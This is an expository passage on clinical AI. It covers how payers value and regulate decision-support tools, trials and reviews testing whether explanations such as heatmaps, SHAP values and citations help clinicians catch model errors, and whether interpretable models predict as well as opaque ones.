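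The trial of CONCERN, the warning system based on nurses' notes, measured deaths and length of stay, which is the kind of evidence payers want. It included more than 60,000 hospital encounters, and similar trials may have to be as large. A small company may be unable to afford one, and the vendor may have updated its model by the time the results appear. If the tool works, waiting for results also delays its benefits. According to Discoveries in Health Policy, the US health department acknowledged in a December 2025 request for comments that the government can be slow to begin paying for valuable treatments and tools.

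Conditional payment is a reasonable compromise if the payer sets in advance what evidence it needs and when it will stop paying. Without an end date, the tool can become part of routine care before anyone learns whether it works, and withdrawing payment will then be much harder.

### Whether explainability counts

Explainability counts in some assessments, but usually as something the company has to describe. In 2020 the French health authority, the Haute Autorité de Santé, published 42 questions for companies seeking reimbursement for devices that use machine learning. The questions cover the device's purpose, data, model and performance, as well as how users can understand the output. NICE's evidence standards for digital technologies, revised in 2022 to cover AI, concentrate on benefits, costs, bias, professional oversight and plans for monitoring performance. Neither body sets a minimum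 score for the quality of an explanation.

In an economic assessment, an explanation has value if it changes health or costs. In the invented example, clinicians kept all 135 flagged patients for another day, including 95 who would not have needed to return. If a clear explanation let clinicians dismiss 30 of those 95 false alarms and no real ones, it would save £30,000 and reduce the tool's cost from £21,000 to £15,000 per QALY. If it led them to dismiss real alarms instead, the tool would become worse value.

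A payer can attribute this saving to the explanation only if a study compares the tool with and without the explanation. The Hartford study did not make that comparison. Evidence that clinicians like a chart might persuade a payer that they will use the tool, but it would not show that the explanation produced the saving.

### Explanations as proof of need

Payers can also use explanations to judge whether a scan, an operation or another day in hospital was medically necessary. An insurer's reviewer usually has to decide this without seeing the patient, so a record of the facts behind a recommendation can help. If an intensive care patient's oxygen level fell overnight, for instance, the reading and its time support the decision not to move the patient that morning.

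A SHAP value is much weaker proof because it does not show that another day in intensive care would help. A reviewer has more use for the reading itself, the guideline it meets, the alternatives the team considered and the clinician's reason for the decision. A language model could easily write a persuasive justification to fit an insurer's criteria, so the record must also let the reviewer check each fact.

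An insurer can also use the same record against the hospital. If a tool predicted a two-day stay and the patient stayed for five, the insurer might question the last three days. In a November 2023 lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group, families alleged that the insurer had used nH Predict, software that estimates how long patients need care after leaving hospital, to stop paying for nursing-home care too soon. UnitedHealth said it used the software as a guide, not to make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue.

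Medicare has begun to use AI in its own reviews. In January 2026 it started a trial called WISeR in six states, where technology companies help review requests for services that Medicare considers prone to waste. A clinician has to confirm any refusal. Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a financial reason to refuse care. Similarly, charging a fee for each use gives vendors a reason to encourage more use.

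Federal rules limit how far insurers can rely on predictions. Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers cover Medicare patients, have to consider each patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. CMS told the plans in February 2024 that they may use an algorithm to help make a decision, but cannot end a patient's care based on its prediction alone. A doctor or other suitably qualified professional has to review any refusal based on medical necessity. California has applied similar limits to health insurers' use of AI since January 2025.

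Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage plans and several other federally regulated payers have also had to give a specific reason when they refuse prior authorisation (approval before treatment) for anything other than drugs. Hospitals will send more of these requests electronically. CMS has made electronic prior authorisation an optional bonus measure for hospitals in 2027 and a required one from 2028, according to the American College of Cardiology's *CMS Releases 2027 IPPS Final Rule* (2026).

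These rules apply to insurers, but they affect what a clinical tool should save. A risk score based on thousands of other patients does not by itself document one patient's need. The tool should save the patient's measurements and the times they were taken, the model version, the output and explanation shown on the screen, and the clinician's decision and reasons. A clinician can then answer the insurer's stated reason with facts from the day of the decision.

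Better records won't settle every dispute, because an explanation can't help a patient if the reviewer disregards it. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general examined a sample of prior authorisation refusals by Medicare Advantage plans and found that 13% of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. In some of these cases the insurer had asked for more documents although the record already contained enough.

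### The payer missing from the design

Neither Langer and colleagues' five stakeholder classes nor Hummel and colleagues' table for the intensive-care tool includes payers. Some payers could fit the existing classes, since a national health service also runs hospitals and Medicare sets rules much as a regulator does. A private insurer, however, may decide whether to pay the hospital for the patient's next day in bed without using or regulating the tool.

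A design team that leaves out the payer can miss part of the cost. The intensive-care team can measure how quickly a bed becomes free, but a patient who moves out may then need more nursing on the ward, a longer stay in a care home or another admission. Other organisations pay for some of this care. Payers can also see from their claims that a discharged patient went to a different hospital, which may not appear in the first hospital's records. A design team that consulted a payer early could plan to measure these results.

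The team would also learn how payment might influence the tool's use. A hospital paid a fixed amount per stay gains from shorter stays, while a hospital paid by the day may gain from longer ones, so the same prediction could lead to different decisions under different contracts.

The team can consult payers without letting them choose the recommendation. Payers could state what evidence they need and what costs they see, while clinicians and patients decide what counts as good care. Insurers would still have a reason to press for predictions of shorter stays, so the team should record their requests and say which ones it accepted.

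### Cost control as clinical advice

Clinicians object that a recommendation presented as a medical judgement can reflect a payer's wish to save money. A screen that recommends discharge may not show whether the reason is the patient's recovery or the cost of the bed. The danger is real, because a language model has given opposite advice on growth hormone for a child depending on whether it was asked to act as the doctor or the insurer. Costs can also distort an estimate of medical need without anyone intending to ration care, as happened with the algorithm that used past costs to measure need.

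Payers reply that unnecessary care harms patients and wastes money. A needless scan can find a harmless abnormality, which may lead to a biopsy that has its own risks. Like payers, doctors and hospitals have a financial interest in the decision if they earn more by providing more care. The head of CMS, Mehmet Oz, complained in November 2026 that separate fees had "rewarded volume over value", as CMS reported.

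The rule limiting routine blood panels in a children's heart unit suggests that decision support can reduce overuse without obvious harm. But evidence that clinicians can safely skip a repeat blood panel does not justify cutting a day in intensive care, because the extra day usually matters more than a second panel a few hours after the first.

In 2014, Congress tried to curb the overuse of advanced scans, such as CT and MRI, by requiring doctors to consult decision support software before ordering them for Medicare outpatients. Medical societies and other groups led by health professionals would write the criteria, and Medicare would pay only if the claim showed that the doctor had consulted them. The programme never got beyond testing, and CMS paused it in 2024 because it could not find a practical way to check claims.

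Its division of work still addresses much of the clinicians' objection. Professionals wrote the medical criteria in public, while the payer checked only whether doctors had consulted those criteria. A tool can keep the same separation. It can cite studies showing that a cheaper drug works equally well, and state separately that the patient's insurer will not cover the expensive one. The doctor can then dispute the medical claim on medical grounds and appeal against the coverage decision.

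## Do explanations improve clinical decisions?

Clinicians, hospital managers, regulators and payers have different reasons for wanting explanations, but all four assume that people who see an explanation catch more errors than people who see only the prediction. Experiments can test this assumption.

### The dispute over requiring explanations

Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, argue that clinical decision support without explanations threatens core ethical values in medicine and could harm patients. They note that every model makes errors, however well its developers validate it. Some errors are random, caused by noise and mistakes in medical records, while others are systematic and arise because the patients in the training data differ from those the hospital treats. A list of the inputs behind a prediction might let a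 doctor notice that the model is relying on something odd about this patient. A laboratory test can't offer that, since doctors understand its chemistry in general but can't explain an individual result. Amann and colleagues would accept good performance alone only where an explanation is impossible.

A model from Mount Sinai hospital in New York picked out high-risk patients from X-rays. It did very well there and badly elsewhere, because it had learned to recognise the X-ray machine that the hospital used for its sickest intensive-care patients. Explanations could have exposed this to the developers before anyone used the model, but developers would have had time and thousands of images to compare. The example doesn't show that a doctor looking at one X-ray would have noticed the problem.

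In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to build justified trust, make decisions transparent or reduce bias in decisions about individual patients. A heatmap shows which part of a scan influenced the model's output, but not what the model found there. The doctor has to infer that, and may assume that the model detected what a doctor would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues would rather rely on thorough validation, both at the developer's own site and elsewhere.

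The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Ghassemi, in a talk summarised in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, recommended using explanations to audit AI systems and find their flaws. Amann and colleagues recommend much the same for developers. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply to the critics that validation alone can't keep people in control of a tool. The two sides still disagree about whether a clinician with one patient and one explanation can tell that the prediction is wrong.

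### A trial with deliberately biased models

The best-known test of whether explanations improve clinical decisions is a randomised trial by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. In the trial, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause.

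Each participant diagnosed two patients without AI and six with it. A sound model supplied the predictions for three of the six, and a model that the researchers had deliberately biased supplied the rest. The researchers randomly assigned 231 participants to see only the predictions and 226 to also see heatmaps on the X-rays.

One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heatmaps showed the models used irrelevant features, such as elderly patients' low bone density. A clinician who understood the heatmap had a good reason to ignore the prediction.

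Without AI, the participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models harmed clinicians' decisions far more than the sound models improved them, and adding heatmaps recovered only about two points of the loss. That difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Heatmaps may help a little, but even a 7.2-point gain would leave clinicians who use a biased model worse off than with no AI.

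The trial is a limited guide to practice. Participants couldn't examine the patients or consult a colleague, and half of the predictions they saw came from biased models, far more than a hospital should tolerate. A chart of vital signs might also be easier to question than a patch of colour on an X-ray. But the models' errors were large and systematic, and the explanations directly indicated them, so conditions were fairly favourable for explanations to work.

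### Trust, speed and accuracy in later studies

Newer studies still find that clinicians like explanations. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. The studies' results differ greatly depending on what the researchers measured. The table includes only studies that measured an outcome directly.

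| Outcome | Studies | Positive result | Mixed, no effect or negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians understood the explanation | 33 | 25 | 8 |
| Clinicians trusted the tool more | 33 | 24 | 9 |
| Clinicians found it useful for their work | 22 | 20 | 2 |
| Diagnoses improved | 34 | 23 | 11 |
| Clinicians resisted wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The 23 studies with better diagnoses are weaker evidence for explanations than they seem, because in some of them researchers compared a tool that explained its predictions with no tool at all. In one study in the review, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% when a heatmap was added. Ud Din and colleagues count this as a positive result, but the predictions account for nearly all of the gain, and the further improvement with the heatmap was not statistically significant.

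Other studies in the review were less encouraging. In an emergency department, 45 physicians received AI predictions with heatmaps while treating real patients and did not change their diagnoses, although the model was highly accurate. When 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with increasingly detailed explanations, more detail made the tool harder to understand and the diagnoses less accurate, but did not change trust in the tool. In another study, clinicians followed the tool in 86% of the cases where its advice was deliberately incorrect.

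The two studies that found a safety benefit did more than add an explanation. One deliberately made it harder to accept the advice quickly, and the other presented opposing arguments. Unlike a list of reasons for the tool's answer, both designs require the clinician to consider that the tool may be wrong.

There is much less evidence on speed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, 2026) could combine only three studies of time. Clinicians with a language model took 0.4 minutes longer on average, but the true effect could be anywhere from about four minutes saved to five minutes lost. These studies measured the effect of having AI, so they don't isolate the time spent on explanations. Explanations can also increase clinicians' confidence and effort without improving their accuracy. Gambetti and colleagues report that explanations generally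 increased trust and confidence in the diagnosis but often made the work more mentally demanding.

### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

A useful experiment reports separately how often clinicians follow correct advice and how often they overrule wrong advice. Clinicians' accuracy alone can't show whether they rely on a tool appropriately, because someone who accepts all of its advice will be just as accurate as the tool.

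*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested plain-language explanations of AI advice drawn from several types of data. Participants followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with an explanation and 69.9% without. They overruled wrong advice 37.7% of the time with an explanation and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. If clinicians respond in the same way and the AI is right about 80 patients in 100, explanations would raise the number of good decisions from about 64 to 67, but about 12 of the 20 errors would get through in either case. The average would improve because the tool is usually right, not because clinicians would be better at noticing when it is wrong.

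An experiment with abstract visual puzzles had a similar result. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw an AI's prediction and then its explanation. When the prediction was wrong, participants answered correctly 33.67% of the time both before and after reading the explanation. Puzzles are very different from medicine, but everyone agrees on their right answers.

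The clinical literature is more mixed. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies. Explanations often increased clinicians' trust in accurate systems and reduced it in error-prone ones. In some studies, however, explanations made clinicians accept more wrong advice. The strongest evidence was that clinicians who trusted AI followed it more, and that wrong advice substantially worsened their decisions. Clinicians often couldn't tell which individual recommendations were wrong, so even those whose trust in a tool matched its overall accuracy could be misled about a particular patient.

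*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another recent review, is more favorable to explanations. It reports that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence in 11 of its 57 studies. One of these studies varied whether the tool was right and found that explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. But the review also lists that study among three with signs of over-reliance or bias. These problems were most likely when the explanation was very reassuring or time was short, and an overall score can hide them, just as average accuracy can.

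Experience probably matters too. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarises a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues, which found that less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that in skin diagnosis experiments by Xu and colleagues, explanations increased automation bias among lay people, whereas experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

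### Citations as explanations

A language model can also cite guidelines, textbooks and case reports to support its answer. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that ways of verifying an AI's output are a more reliable safeguard than explanations of it. Citations seem to give doctors a way to verify the answer, and the FDA's exempt cancer tool relies on much the same idea.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested citations with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answer and sources from CORA, a system that searches medical documents before it replies. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, regardless of what they thought of that answer, and could then change their own answer.

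The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. Chanda and colleagues then examined the cases in which the physician and CORA had disagreed and one of them was right.

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right: physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
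| CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The physicians had good reason to be persuaded when a source seemed to support CORA's answer. On questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them thought a source supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But when CORA was wrong and a source still seemed to support its answer, physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases.

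Those 23 cases are too few for a precise estimate. The experiment also had no group that saw CORA's answers without sources, so it doesn't establish that the sources changed anyone's mind. Questions where a wrong answer looks well supported may just be harder. Even so, the physicians had read the sources and rated them one by one, which is more checking than they would have time for in a busy clinic.

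CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, a model well behind the leading ones in 2026. With GPT-5, CORA correctly answered 93.0% of a larger set of questions. Better models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot, and doctors who rarely see errors get little practice at catching them.

### When two explanations disagree

An explanation can also mislead when the prediction is right. Two respected methods may explain the same prediction differently, which researchers call the disagreement problem.

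Suppose a model gives a patient with normal readings a 10% risk of deteriorating. Fast breathing or a need for extra oxygen adds 30 percentage points, but having both still adds only 30, because the model treats them as signs of the same problem. A fever adds five points. The model gives a patient with all three a 45% risk.

One method resets one input at a time to normal and records how far the risk falls. When the breathing rate is reset, the need for oxygen still keeps the risk at 45%, so breathing gets a score of zero. Oxygen gets zero for the same reason. With SHAP, whichever of the two is added first raises the risk by 30 points and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average of 15.

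| Input | Reset one at a time | SHAP, starting from normal readings |
|---|---|---|
| Fast breathing | 0 | +15 |
| Need for oxygen | 0 | +15 |
| Fever | +5 | +5 |

Both calculations are correct. The first measures how the score would change if only one reading were normal, while SHAP divides the whole rise in risk among the readings. But a nurse might look for an infection after seeing the first list, and would probably check the patient's lungs after seeing the SHAP list.

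Rahman and colleagues showed this kind of disagreement to the 14 Australian critical-care doctors and nurses whose views on trust appear earlier. The prototype warned up to eight hours ahead that a patient would deteriorate, and listed the three main factors identified by each of two methods. For one patient, one method's top factor was the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's alarm, while the other method did not list it. For another, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

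Most participants were not worried by the disagreement between explanations. They planned to examine the patient anyway, and three said different explanations could lead to the same decision. One senior doctor could think of many cases in which separate pieces of evidence supported the same conclusion. Some took the disagreement as a reason to look more closely at the alert. But three thought ambiguous factors could cause confusion, and the same senior doctor said information out of context could make him or her less certain.

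Their tolerance makes sense for an alert that mainly prompts clinicians to see the patient. It would make less sense if clinicians used the listed factors to decide which treatment to start. Rahman and colleagues also used only correct alerts, so participants never had to work out whether a disagreement meant the alert was false. The researchers recommend studying conflicting predictions next. In a hospital, staff would normally see only one method's list and would not know that another method disagreed.

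### How researchers test explanations

Gambetti and colleagues divide tests into three levels. The most realistic has experts do real tasks with the tool. The second costs less and gives simplified tasks to people who may not be experts, while the third costs the least and involves no people. They recommend the most realistic level for medicine, but even the studies with clinicians typically included fewer than 25 of them and often relied on interviews, questionnaires or asking people to think aloud.

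These methods are good at finding a confusing chart but poor at measuring how often people miss a wrong prediction, because that takes many decisions with known right answers. Ud Din and colleagues rated about three in five of the studies they reviewed as having a high risk of bias, and the median study had ten clinicians. One of the eight studies they rated most reliable compared explanation methods using 118 participants who were not experts. In an earlier version of their review, Jackson and colleagues found only five studies that measured clinicians' attitudes, decisions and performance together. Without all three measures, researchers can't easily tell why a tool helped or failed.

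*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) offers a 14-item checklist based partly on the Australian interviews. Clinicians use four-point scales to rate how relevant, coherent and actionable an explanation is. Developers report how often the explanation is correct, the method's confidence level, and whether the explanation varies with small design changes or disagrees with other methods. They also compare the main inputs behind right and wrong predictions, which could reveal a pattern like the one involving the X-ray machine at Mount Sinai.

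The checklist would improve on much current practice, since developers who followed it would have to do more than show one attractive chart. But none of its items requires measuring whether clinicians make better decisions or catch more errors. Its coherence standard can also reward misleading explanations. If a biased model predicts pneumonia because the patient is old, an explanation that highlights the lungs would hide the bias and still score well, whereas an accurate one would score badly because it looks odd to clinicians. Developers should therefore check that an explanation reflects the model before they ask clinicians whether it makes sense.

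### Whether AI would decide better alone

In August 2026, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argued in JAMA (*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*) that a doctor's review of AI advice, which explanations are meant to improve, may soon do harm. They expect AI alone to give better care than doctors working with or without AI in tasks such as diagnosis, choosing tests and managing chronic disease. They predict that AI will probably be ready for use without a doctor in some areas of practice by 2030.

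Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes direct comparisons of AI with physicians or standard care. OpenAI's o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. A Microsoft system was right about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases, though the physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In a trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

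The argument against review rests on a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covered 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. Combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) found that explanations did not account for the differences between studies. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 52 studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that clinicians and AI together rarely achieve everything their combined strengths would allow.

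Trials with language models fit this pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three. In 2024, doctors with GPT-4 diagnosed no better than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did very well alone. In 2025, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about managing patients but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In 2026, doctors diagnosed better with an AI's opinion, whether they saw it before or after forming their own, but again they did not clearly outperform the AI.

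A doctor's review can become less useful as the model improves. Suppose an AI is right about 900 of 1,000 patients, and the doctor who reviews its advice corrects 40 of the 100 errors but overrules 5% of the right answers, which is 45. Review then lowers the number of correct decisions from 900 to 895. If a new model is right about 980 patients and the doctor corrects and overrules it at the same rates, the doctor fixes eight errors and introduces 49, so review lowers the number from 980 to 939.

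An explanation could help the doctor find more of the AI's 20 errors or overrule fewer of its 980 right answers. The experiments give better evidence for the second effect. Fewer mistaken overrules would raise the number of correct answers above 939, but review beats the AI alone only if the doctor corrects more errors than they introduce. With eight corrections, mistaken overrules would have to fall from 49 to seven or fewer. An explanation that simply made the doctor agree with the AI more often could also prevent some of those eight corrections.

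John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, replied in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that AI supports the practice of medicine and that a diagnostic test alone isn't the practice of medicine. A framework the association published with the Digital Medicine Society lists human connection, clinical judgement and responsible use of technology as lasting duties of physicians. Whyte has a point that medicine involves more than diagnosis, since someone has to learn what a frightened patient wants and persuade a reluctant one to take a drug. But this doesn't rebut the narrower claim that a doctor who checks an AI's diagnosis may make it worse.

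Most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, as Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge, and *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) warns that such results do not establish safety or effectiveness in real care. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) reports that in 2025, earlier models did worse when they had to ask follow-up questions or work with incomplete information. Newer models are much stronger, so these weaknesses may have shrunk. Two of Emanuel's three co-authors also have a financial interest in AI-led care: Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

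Doctors can improve diagnoses even when an AI is strong. ScienceBlog's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Medical Diagnoses* describes a study of more than 2,100 cases in which combining the diagnoses of physicians and five language models gave better results than either group alone, because they tended to make different errors. That benefit depends on doctors forming their opinions independently. A doctor who first reads the AI's conclusion and a persuasive explanation may repeat the AI's error.

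### The trial that would settle the question

Giving staff wrong advice about real patients would be unethical, so the trial would need two stages. In the first, clinicians would work through realistic simulated cases, some with deliberately wrong predictions. Researchers would randomly assign clinicians to see the prediction alone, with its real explanation, or with a false one. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used false explanations in ten cases, shuffling the inputs and their contributions without telling the physicians. If clinicians do equally well with real and false explanations, they are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

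In the second stage, researchers would work in hospitals. For a tool like the one for intensive care coordinators, they could randomly assign units to see predictions with or without explanations. In a third group, coordinators would record their own judgement before seeing the tool's output. This would show whether forming an independent opinion first protects people from the tool's errors, and whether the protection is worth the extra time. It might not be worth it, since Liu, Zhang and colleagues found greater benefits when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together.

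Deciding which predictions were wrong would be difficult. If staff keep a patient in intensive care because the tool predicts a readmission, and the patient recovers, the outcome alone does not show whether the warning was false. A panel of specialists who did not know the prediction or the patient's study group could review the later records and judge whether the patient had been ready to move. Comparing the tool's unaided advice with the same judgements would also test the claim that AI does better alone.

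The trial would have to be large because errors are uncommon. Suppose coordinators overrule 40% of wrong predictions without explanations, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%. The standard formula gives about 390 wrong predictions per group. If the tool is wrong about one patient in ten, each group needs about 3,900 patients, and more in practice because decisions by the same coordinator tend to be alike. A study with ten clinicians and a few dozen cases has almost no chance of detecting such a difference.

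Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend that such trials run in several hospitals, as part of ordinary work, and that researchers register their plans in advance. The main result should be the share of wrong predictions that clinicians overrule, alongside the share of right ones they follow. Researchers should report trust, time per decision, deaths and readmissions separately. If explanations only made coordinators follow right predictions more often, a hospital could reasonably keep the explanations, but it would need some other protection against wrong predictions.

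## Does an explainable model predict less well?

A hospital that distrusts post-hoc explanations could instead use an inherently interpretable model. Many people assume that such a model must be less accurate, because a simple formula can't capture everything in a patient's record. If they are right, someone has to decide how many patients' deterioration can go unnoticed in exchange for a simpler model. Clinicians might accept a few missed cases so they can check alerts themselves, and regulators might accept a few so they can inspect the model before anyone uses it. Managers and payers would weigh the missed cases against what they save on testing and software.

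### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls the trade-off between explainability and accuracy a myth, at least for structured data (tables of meaningful measurements such as age and blood pressure). She argues that on such data, logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, often predicts about as well as a neural network.

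She also objects to comparing algorithms once on a fixed dataset. In practice, analysts study the results, correct the data and try again, which is easier with a model they can read. When she helped predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on fixed data, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved the predictions significantly.

Rudin accepts that good interpretable models take more work, because software has to search for one that is both small and accurate. One method minimises the share of training cases the model gets wrong plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, the model gains a rule only if that rule cuts errors by at least one percentage point. The penalty makes explicit how much accuracy can be given up for a simpler model, but the developer usually sets it without asking the people who will use the model.

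Rudin considers two mandates for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would ban an opaque model wherever an equally accurate interpretable one exists. The weaker one would make sellers of opaque models report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task. The weaker mandate seems a sensible start for medicine, because buyers would know the accuracy gap for each tool. However, a company that profits from a secret model has little reason to build a strong rival to it, so someone independent should run the comparison.

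### How an additive model exposes a dangerous pattern

A generalised additive model is more flexible than logistic regression but still readable. In logistic regression, each extra year of age adds the same amount to the risk score. An additive model learns a curve for each input, so age might matter little until 65 and a great deal after that:

score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(breathing rate) + f₃(asthma) + …

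*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the explainable boosting machine, a modern additive model from Microsoft Research. The software adds up the contributions of the inputs and converts the total into a probability. A person can therefore plot each input's curve and read off exactly what that input contributed to one patient's total.

Suppose a pneumonia model has a baseline score of −3.0. A patient's fast breathing adds 1.2, low oxygen adds 0.8 and asthma subtracts 0.4. The total is −1.4, which corresponds to a 20% risk of death. Without the asthma term, the total would be −1.0 and the risk 27%. A doctor who sees that asthma lowers the score should be alarmed, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

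In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network gave a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived 86% of the time, and logistic regression did so 77% of the time. But a third model, made of readable rules, had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. A hospital that relied on the prediction to send them home would have withheld the care that made their risk low. The researchers rejected the neural network because they couldn't tell what other patterns like this it had learned.

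Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), using an additive model that also included some pairs of inputs. It learned the asthma pattern too, but this time doctors could see the pattern on a graph, and the developers could remove or redraw the term behind it. The model ranked 85.8% of pairs of patients correctly, compared with 84.6% for a random forest, an opaque combination of many decision trees.

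Removing the asthma term could lower the model's score on past records, in which patients with asthma did die less often. A safer model can therefore look worse when its accuracy is measured on old data. Doctors noticed the asthma term only because it contradicted what they knew, and they might miss a subtler error in the sodium curve, particularly if they had 100 curves to read. A global SHAP chart might also have exposed the asthma pattern in the neural network, but the developers couldn't have fixed it by deleting one term.

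### Comparisons on clinical records

Two studies compared logistic regression with XGBoost, an opaque method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) used MIMIC-IV, a large public set of American hospital records. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) used the demonstration version of eICU, a collection of intensive-care records. The table shows how often each model ranked a pair of patients correctly; guessing would be right 50% of the time.

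| Prediction | Data | Logistic regression | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission to hospital | MIMIC-IV, 62,285 test cases | 67.5% | 69.6% |
| Death in hospital | eICU demonstration set, 2,353 stays | 82.3% | 85.5% |

The readmission gap is small but probably not due to chance, because the test set was large. At the thresholds the researchers used, XGBoost flagged 64.1% of readmissions and logistic regression 59.9%, and about 28% of each model's alerts were correct. A hospital might care about that four-point difference, although neither model predicts readmission well.

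The intensive-care gap looks larger but is less certain, since only 191 patients died in the whole dataset. Logistic regression did slightly better (0.345 against 0.332) on a second measure, which summarises positive predictive value across thresholds, but chance could explain either result.

Neither study tested an additive model, so the best interpretable model might have come closer to XGBoost. The 1990s pneumonia results show that the gap can be large even on structured data if the interpretable model fits badly. For ordinary clinical records, though, a developer who claims to need an opaque model should have to show how much better it predicts than a good additive one.

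### Images, waveforms and free text

Rudin's argument is weakest where the raw data have no inputs that are meaningful on their own. A points score can use a patient's age, but a single pixel in a photograph of a mole means nothing by itself. In the *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, a combination of opaque models outperformed dermatologists in German clinics. A simple model could use features that a dermatologist records, such as an uneven border, but it would depend on the dermatologist noticing them.

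Waveforms such as ECGs raise the same problem. A simple model can use the heart rate and the length of each interval, but it misses any detail of the wave's shape that nobody thought to measure. For free text, *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025) used a language model to predict deaths from admission notes. A simple model that counts words could easily confuse "sepsis" with "no sign of sepsis".

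Rudin concedes that deep learning has greatly improved computer vision, but argues that developers can build some interpretability into these neural networks without losing accuracy. For instance, a network can compare parts of a new image with examples from past cases. Such a model is easier to question than an ordinary network, but a doctor still can't redo its calculation by hand.

The tool for intensive care coordinators falls between these cases, because it uses vital signs measured over many hours. An additive model could use each sign's latest value, lowest value and recent trend. The tool's developers would have to test whether relying on those summaries makes its predictions much less accurate.

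### Whether a post-hoc explanation is faithful

A post-hoc explanation does not reduce accuracy, because it leaves the opaque model's predictions unchanged, but it can misdescribe how the model reached them. Rudin points out that if an explanation reproduced the model perfectly, nobody would need the original model. An approximation that agrees with the model for 90% of patients is wrong about the other 10%, and the clinician can't tell which patients those are.

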